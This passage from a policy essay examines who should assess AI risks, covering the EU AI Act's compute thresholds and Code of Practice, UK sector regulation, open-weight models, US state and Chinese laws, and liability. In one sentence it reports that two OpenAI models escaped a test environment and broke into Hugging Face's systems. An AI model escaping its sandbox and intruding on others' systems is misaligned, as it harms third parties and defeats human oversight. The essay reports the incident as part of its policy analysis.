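They argue for regulating uses, but they don't exempt providers from responsibility for downstream harm, even though they accept that many uses are hard or even impossible for a provider to foresee. A provider controls what it releases. And because most other companies depend on a few providers for models and computing power, those providers have great influence over what anyone else can build and sell. Both reasons would hold even if a provider knew nothing about a particular use.

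Andrew Ng, a machine-learning researcher and entrepreneur, and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, went further in 2024. They opposed California's SB 1047, a bill on the most advanced models, and argued that governments should regulate applications rather than the technology itself. Ng compared a model to an electric motor, which can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb, and thought it absurd to hold the motor's manufacturer liable for the bomb. LeCun warned that developers would stop developing if they were held responsible for bad uses of products that others had built.

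The best answer is that rules about applications work only if people obey them. A hospital that misuses a model could lose its licence and reputation, but a criminal gang has neither, and the police may never find it. The developer may be the last party in the chain that the law can reach. The comparison with a motor also fails for some abilities. A bomb maker who buys a motor still has to design the bomb, whereas Mythos both found the flaws and wrote the attacks. These arguments justify duties concerning a small number of dangerous abilities, but they give no reason to make a provider assess the fairness of every employer's hiring tool.

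### Open-weight models

Developers of open-weight models also object that they can neither see nor stop what happens after a download. The AI Alliance, a coalition of companies, universities and non-profits that promotes open AI, made this case in its comments on NIST's first draft. It argued that a developer can't anticipate every use, and that the same task can carry very different risks. A poor summary of a restaurant's lunch options matters less than a poor summary of threats from a terrorist organisation. The company that builds the product is therefore often better placed to reduce the risk.

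The Alliance objected especially to advice that developers should be able to monitor a model's use and withdraw access to it. Much of an open model's value comes from the lack of central control. For instance, a hospital can run one on its own computers without sending patient records to the provider, and the provider can't change or discontinue the model while the hospital depends on it. Liability raises a similar problem. In *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models* (2023), Bommasani, Kapoor and colleagues warned that holding developers liable for what modified versions produce would hurt open developers most, since users can alter open models to generate illegal content.

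The usual reply is that open release is irreversible. If a closed model turns out to be dangerous, its provider can block users, add safeguards or withdraw it. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) points out that the developer of an open model cannot do this. It therefore urges developers of highly capable models to consider, before they publish, the possible harms and safer ways to gain the benefits of openness. AISI describes the risk of misuse as persistent once a dangerous model is public, because people can remove its safeguards and run copies on private machines.

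Both arguments can be right, because they concern different duties. The developer of an open model can't monitor every copy, so a law requiring it would amount to a ban on open release. But the developer can test the model before release, including a version with its safeguards removed. This testing matters more for an open model than for a closed one, because the developer can't withdraw copies that others have downloaded. The developer also chose to give up control, which makes its lack of control a weaker excuse.

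Any one country would struggle to enforce such a duty. In *Uncensorable, Unmonitorable, Uncontrollable* (2026), the newsletter writer Sophie observed that the best open-weight models are Chinese and that even Meta, long the leading Western advocate of open release, had kept its most capable model closed. A British or American rule could bind companies that host these models domestically, as Narayanan and Kapoor's monitoring proposal would, but not someone running a downloaded copy in private.

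### Britain's sector regulators

Britain has tried regulating AI by use. In a March 2023 white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, the government asked existing regulators to apply five principles in their own fields: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability, and a way for people to contest decisions. It created no new AI regulator and, at first, no new legal duties. The financial regulator would oversee banks' use of AI, for example, and the medicines regulator would oversee diagnostic software. Each already knew the businesses it supervised and what could go wrong in them.

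The approach suits a hiring tool or a skin-cancer scanner, but the government acknowledged in February 2024, in its response to the consultation on the white paper, that the most capable general-purpose models did not fit within any single regulator's remit. If a gang uses such a model to attack water companies, for instance, the water regulators can demand better security from the companies but have no authority over the model's developer. The government also wrote that the organisations using these models might be poorly placed to identify or reduce the risks, and it suggested that developers might eventually need binding duties.

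AISI partly fills the gap. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, it has tested the most advanced models since November 2023 in areas that matter for national security and public safety. It can warn regulators but is not one itself. *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models* (Figueiredo, June 2026) reported that financial regulators were seeking more information about frontier AI.

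In October, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) described a government struggling to agree on how far new rules should go and which risks they should address. That month, ministers proposed a new clause for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The clause would give the government broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems, according to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026). This power would cover the developers that sector regulators cannot reach.

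A general AI law is further off. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported on December 2, 2026, that the government would seek an international agreement on human control of AI before introducing its own AI law, despite pressure from Parliament for stronger oversight at home. Prime Minister Andy Burnham had called on nations on November 30 to agree that humans must always keep control of AI (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). Britain will chair the G20 group of large economies in 2027 and wants it to adopt a "Manchester Compact", which would include human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026).

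Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, told the BBC that one reason for waiting is his fear that a purely British law could cut the country off from the newest models (Constantin, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*, December 7, 2026). Sector regulators rarely face this problem, because a hospital can't leave Britain to avoid a rule, while a foreign developer can decline to offer its model there.

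## Who must assess the risks under current law, and who wanted it otherwise?

The European Union has already passed the kind of law that Britain is putting off. Its AI Act binds any company that supplies a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based. But the European Commission had hardly considered such models when it proposed the Act.

### How the AI Act came to cover models

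In April 2021 the European Commission proposed to sort AI systems by the use their makers intended. It would ban a few uses, such as social scoring, and impose demanding duties on a list of "high-risk" ones. The final law keeps that structure, and the Commission's *AI Act* overview lists CV-sorting software, exam scoring and credit scoring as high-risk. Under the proposal, the maker of a hiring tool would have had to assess the risks of using it in hiring, but a company selling a model with no particular purpose would have had almost nothing to assess.

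In December 2022, national governments in the Council of the EU tried to close this gap by extending the high-risk requirements, in a form to be settled later, to any general-purpose system that someone might use for a high-risk purpose. A provider could avoid these requirements if it excluded all high-risk uses in its instructions and did so in good faith. The legal scholars Philipp Hacker, Andreas Engel and Marco Mauer objected in 2023 that no provider could analyse every imaginable high-risk use, as the proposal would require. They wanted the law to focus on the companies that use models for high-risk purposes.

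Campaigners argued the opposite in a brief that the AI Now Institute, an American research group, published in April 2023 with dozens of other experts and organisations. They said that many harms begin in the training data and design, which a downstream company can neither inspect nor change, and that a developer should not escape responsibility with a standard disclaimer. The European Parliament came close to this view in June 2023. Its text would have required the provider of any foundation model to identify and reduce reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy.

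In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for models. They proposed "mandatory self-regulation" through codes of conduct, with no penalties at first, and argued that the risks lay in the applications. France and Germany also had promising young developers, Mistral and Aleph Alpha.

The December 2023 compromise produced the Act's two tiers. Parliament got binding duties, and the three governments got a light first tier and a code that companies could follow to show compliance. The compromise left out Parliament's broadest demand, that the provider of any foundation model assess foreseeable risks to people's rights.

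### The compute threshold

The negotiators used the amount of computation in training to decide which models belonged in the upper tier. The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP) is among the most capable and so carries systemic risk.

A provider can work out this number before anyone has used the model, because it has to reserve the computing power in advance. In its 2025 guidelines, reproduced by PPC Land (2025), the Commission tells providers to estimate the total before the main training run begins. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold. It may argue that the model is weaker than the most advanced ones, but it can't use its safeguards as grounds for leaving the upper tier, and its duties continue while the Commission considers the argument. The Commission can also place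 a model that falls below the threshold in the upper tier if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

The independent experts who chaired the drafting of the European Commission's safety chapter wrote it assuming that only 5 to 15 providers would have these duties. In July 2025, the policy brief *From Code to Compliance* (Soder and Prović, 2025) put the number of models above the threshold at about 33. The two figures are not directly comparable, because one provider can have several models. But the chairs also cited estimates that there would be hundreds of such models within a few years. A company well behind the leaders could then face a procedure designed for OpenAI and Google.

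The chairs suggested raising the threshold, taking capabilities into account, or giving providers a quick way to contest the classification. Each would keep the tier small. But because the guidelines treat "most advanced" as a standard that rises with the technology, a new model that only matches last year's best might fall outside the tier even though it is just as dangerous as last year's best was. Whether that matters depends on how well society has adapted in the meantime.

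### When a modifier becomes a provider

A company that trains someone else's model further may become a provider itself. According to the European Commission, this happens only in exceptional cases, when the modification uses more than one third of the computation used to train the original model.

Suppose a developer trained a model with 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below the systemic-risk threshold. Someone who modified the model would become a provider if the modification used more than 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A law firm that trained the model further on its own contracts might use 10²¹ FLOP, which is 1/2,000 of that amount.

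Modifiers often don't know how much computation the original developer used. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains that fixed figures apply if the modifier can't be expected to know or estimate that amount. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* gives these figures as one third of 10²³ FLOP for ordinary models and one third of 10²⁵ for those with systemic risk. If a developer keeps its figure secret, its customers can end up with more duties. In the example, a modifier without the developer's figure would become a provider at about 3.3 × 10²² FLOP, a sixtieth of the amount that would otherwise apply.

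The new provider's duties cover only the modification, so it documents its changes and the data it added. If the original model carries systemic risk, the new provider must also notify the Commission. The rule doesn't apply to the original developer. According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), anything the original developer does to its own model after the main training run counts as work on the same model.

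Computation is a poor measure of how much a modification changes the risk. Someone can strip the safeguards from an open-weight model with a tiny fraction of the original computation, and connecting a model to a payment system takes no training. The guidelines allow some flexibility, because the one-third rule is only an indication of a significant change. The underlying test, quoted by PYMNTS, is whether the modified model differs significantly from the original in generality, capability or systemic risk. The guidelines also do not bind the courts.

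A company that builds a hiring tool has separate duties under the high-risk rules, however little training it does. But the EU has postponed those rules. 高 (2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* that they will apply from December 2, 2027, and from August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The Commission has been able to enforce model providers' duties since August 2, 2026. For at least sixteen months, the Act requires the most advanced providers to assess catastrophic risks but does not require the builder of a hiring tool to check whether it rejects qualified women. Discrimination law still applies, but enforcement usually begins after someone complains.

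### Who signed the Code, and who objected to it

OpenAI and Mistral signed the Code of Practice early, and Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon followed. xAI signed only the safety chapter because it objected to the rules on copyright. Meta refused to sign, as PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reported. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, said the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Companies that refuse to sign must still meet the Act's duties and persuade the Commission that their own methods are adequate. Soder and Prović expected these companies to face closer scrutiny.

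Digital-rights groups complained instead that the first draft of the Code concentrated on the wrong risks. CDT Europe, the Brussels arm of the Center for Democracy & Technology, noted that the list of systemic risks began with cyber offence and weapons and ended with discrimination. It called this backwards, because researchers had already documented bias in general-purpose models, while there was little evidence that they added much to the danger of cyberattacks. It also wanted the list to cover privacy, sexual images of children and intimate images made without consent.

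Hugging Face, which runs the main platform for sharing AI models, made a related argument in its commentary *EU AI Act* (2024). It expected the most harm from companies putting immature AI into important services on a huge scale, for example if faulty AI-written code caused a worldwide computer outage. It thought large-scale persuasion depended too much on context for anyone to evaluate it by examining the model alone. It also suspected that the draft favoured certain risks because the largest developers had already written safety policies about them.

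The objection about cyberattacks is less convincing now, given what Mythos could do by April 2026. The objection about discrimination remains stronger, because the final Code leaves discrimination out of the four risks that every signatory must assess. The groups got much of what they wanted on intimate images through a separate ban. The EU has since prohibited AI systems that generate sexual images of children or of people who have not consented, with effect from December 2026. Providers don't have to foresee that use for the ban to apply.

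CDT Europe asked that providers tell the companies building on their models how they looked for bias in their training data. The first draft would have required providers to tell only the AI Office, although a company building a hiring tool needs that information more than the regulator does.

### The AI Office's first requests

The Commission can now demand information, evaluate models, order changes, restrict access to the market and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions. Dozens of companies received requests, according to Boursorama's *IA : après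 une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026).

In Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the Commission had asked companies how they protect their models from theft, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor use after release. More than 30 companies had to explain how they comply with copyright law.

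The question about monitoring bears most directly on unforeseen uses. The requests came soon after security incidents at several leading developers. In one, which OpenAI confirmed in July, two of its models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. That failure occurred in a setting the provider controlled, not through a customer's unexpected use of the models.

In September a Commission spokesman said that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The AI Office has also opened a channel through which downstream providers can complain that a model's provider has given them inadequate documentation, and this may do more to address ordinary risks. The builder of a hiring tool could use the channel, for example, though it may hesitate to report a supplier it depends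 on.

### California, Colorado and China

American states and China have divided the work in other ways.

| Law | Who has the duty | What triggers it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 1047 | Developers of the largest models, and some companies that modify them | Over 10²⁶ FLOP and $100 million in training costs | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| California, SB 53 | Developers of the largest models, with more duties for those earning over $500 million a year | Over 10²⁶ FLOP, including later training | In force since January 2026 |
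| Colorado, 2024 law and its 2026 replacement | Developers and deployers, separately | Use of AI in important decisions, such as hiring or lending | Replaced before it took effect; new law starts January 1, 2027 |
| China, Interim Measures for generative AI | Companies offering generative AI services to the public | Public availability; security assessment if the service could influence public opinion | In force since August 2023 |

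SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care that their models did not cause or materially enable mass casualties or comparable disasters. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it partly because it singled out models by size and cost without considering whether anyone used them in a risky setting. Yet SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, also selects models by computation. The main difference is that SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks and then do what they have published, rather than setting a general standard of care. They must also report serious safety incidents to a state agency, and these reports are not public.

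Colorado's 2024 law required developers of high-risk AI systems to take reasonable care against foreseeable discrimination arising from the systems' "intended and contracted uses", so they did not have to anticipate other uses. Deployers had to carry out impact assessments. The 2026 replacement drops both the duty of care and the impact assessments, so the law will no longer require anyone to assess these risks. Developers will still have to give deployers information about intended uses and known limitations, and deployers will have to tell people when AI plays a part in a major decision and explain unfavourable results.

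In China, whoever offers the service to the public, including through a programming interface, must assess the risks. Official guidance from 2024 lists 31 risks, from subversion to discrimination, and calls for companies to test their models with a bank of at least 2,000 questions. The test concerns what the model may say, so a provider can pass it without knowing what its customers do, and the results reveal little about whether a hospital can rely on the answers.

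### What developers have proposed

Leading developers have mostly accepted duties concerning extreme dangers and tried to leave the rest to their customers. In 2022 OpenAI told EU officials that GPT-3 was not high-risk in itself, though customers might use it in high-risk ways. In March 2025 Google argued to the White House that a developer often can't see or control what a deployer does, and that deployers are often best placed to understand and monitor the risks of downstream uses.

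In 2023, Microsoft proposed that governments license the most capable models and apply existing law to the products built on them. In 2025, Anthropic called for transparency rules that would apply only to the largest developers, and endorsed SB 53.

These positions serve the companies' interests, but they also roughly match what each party can observe. Google's argument is sound about who knows what, but it doesn't follow that deployers should bear all the cost. The argument is also much weaker when the developer withholds test results that a deployer would need.

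### Who pays when harm occurs

Courts can hold a provider liable for harm even if no regulator required it to assess the risk. American courts have long dealt with a similar problem in manufacturing, where the maker of a component is generally liable if the component itself was defective, or if the maker took a substantial part in fitting it into a product and this made the product defective. If a toy company writes reckless instructions for a sound language model, the toy company would normally pay damages, though the model's provider might have to pay too if it helped design the toy. Courts are still working out when a model counts as a product.

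The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and applies to products sold from December 9, 2026. The maker of a defective component can be liable alongside the manufacturer of the finished product. The component maker has a defence if the defect came from the design of the finished product, or if scientific and technical knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect. The second defence depends on what anyone could have discovered, so a provider can't rely on it merely because it didn't look for the defect.

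Some scholars would rely less on foreseeability. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in 1970 that the cost of accidents should fall on whoever can avoid them most cheaply. By that test, a provider should usually pay when a model is easily tricked into revealing customers' data, and an employer should usually pay when nobody checks a shortlist of job applicants. The test is harder to apply when one party must learn of a weakness from another before it can prevent the harm cheaply.

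Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, proposed in 2024 that developers of advanced AI should be strictly liable (liable even if they took reasonable care) for harm from its most dangerous capabilities. Courts would then not have to decide which precautions a developer should have taken, and developers would have a reason to investigate risks for as long as it was worth the expense. Because no company could pay for a large enough catastrophe, Weil also proposed compulsory insurance, and extra damages in smaller cases that could easily have become disasters.

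### What experts expect and what companies acknowledge

On its face, the survey of 272 specialists mentioned earlier supports strong duties for providers. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used the Delphi method, in which experts give anonymous ratings, read one another's reasons and may then revise their answers. The experts rated responsibility on a scale of 1 to 5, and developers of general-purpose AI received a median of 4 or 5 on nearly all 24 risks. Governments, regulators and standards bodies also generally received 4 or 5. The people affected by AI mostly received 2 or 3, although the experts judged them among the most vulnerable.

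The survey defined responsibility as an actor's obligation to lead, its capability to address the risk, and its causal contribution to the harm, so experts rated all three at once. An expert could give developers a 5 for discrimination in hiring thinking that they can assess it, or thinking that they can't but should pay someone else to do it. The ratings therefore show whom experts expect to act, but not who is able to assess a risk.

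In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri and colleagues examined documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies. Of the 13 general-purpose AI developers among the 100 largest, eleven (85%) publicly acknowledged discrimination as a risk, but only two (15%) acknowledged misalignment. Discrimination depends heavily on how a customer uses the model, whereas the developer is usually best placed to study misalignment. Developers may acknowledge discrimination more often because companies tend to report risks to their own finances, and discrimination can lead to lawsuits.

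With only 13 companies in the sample, one more acknowledgement would raise a percentage by almost eight points. The researchers also counted what companies wrote, which may differ from what they study internally. The sample excludes OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek because they were not publicly traded when the researchers drew it in December 2025. Including them might well have raised the figure for misalignment, since Anthropic's risk report has a separate section on it.
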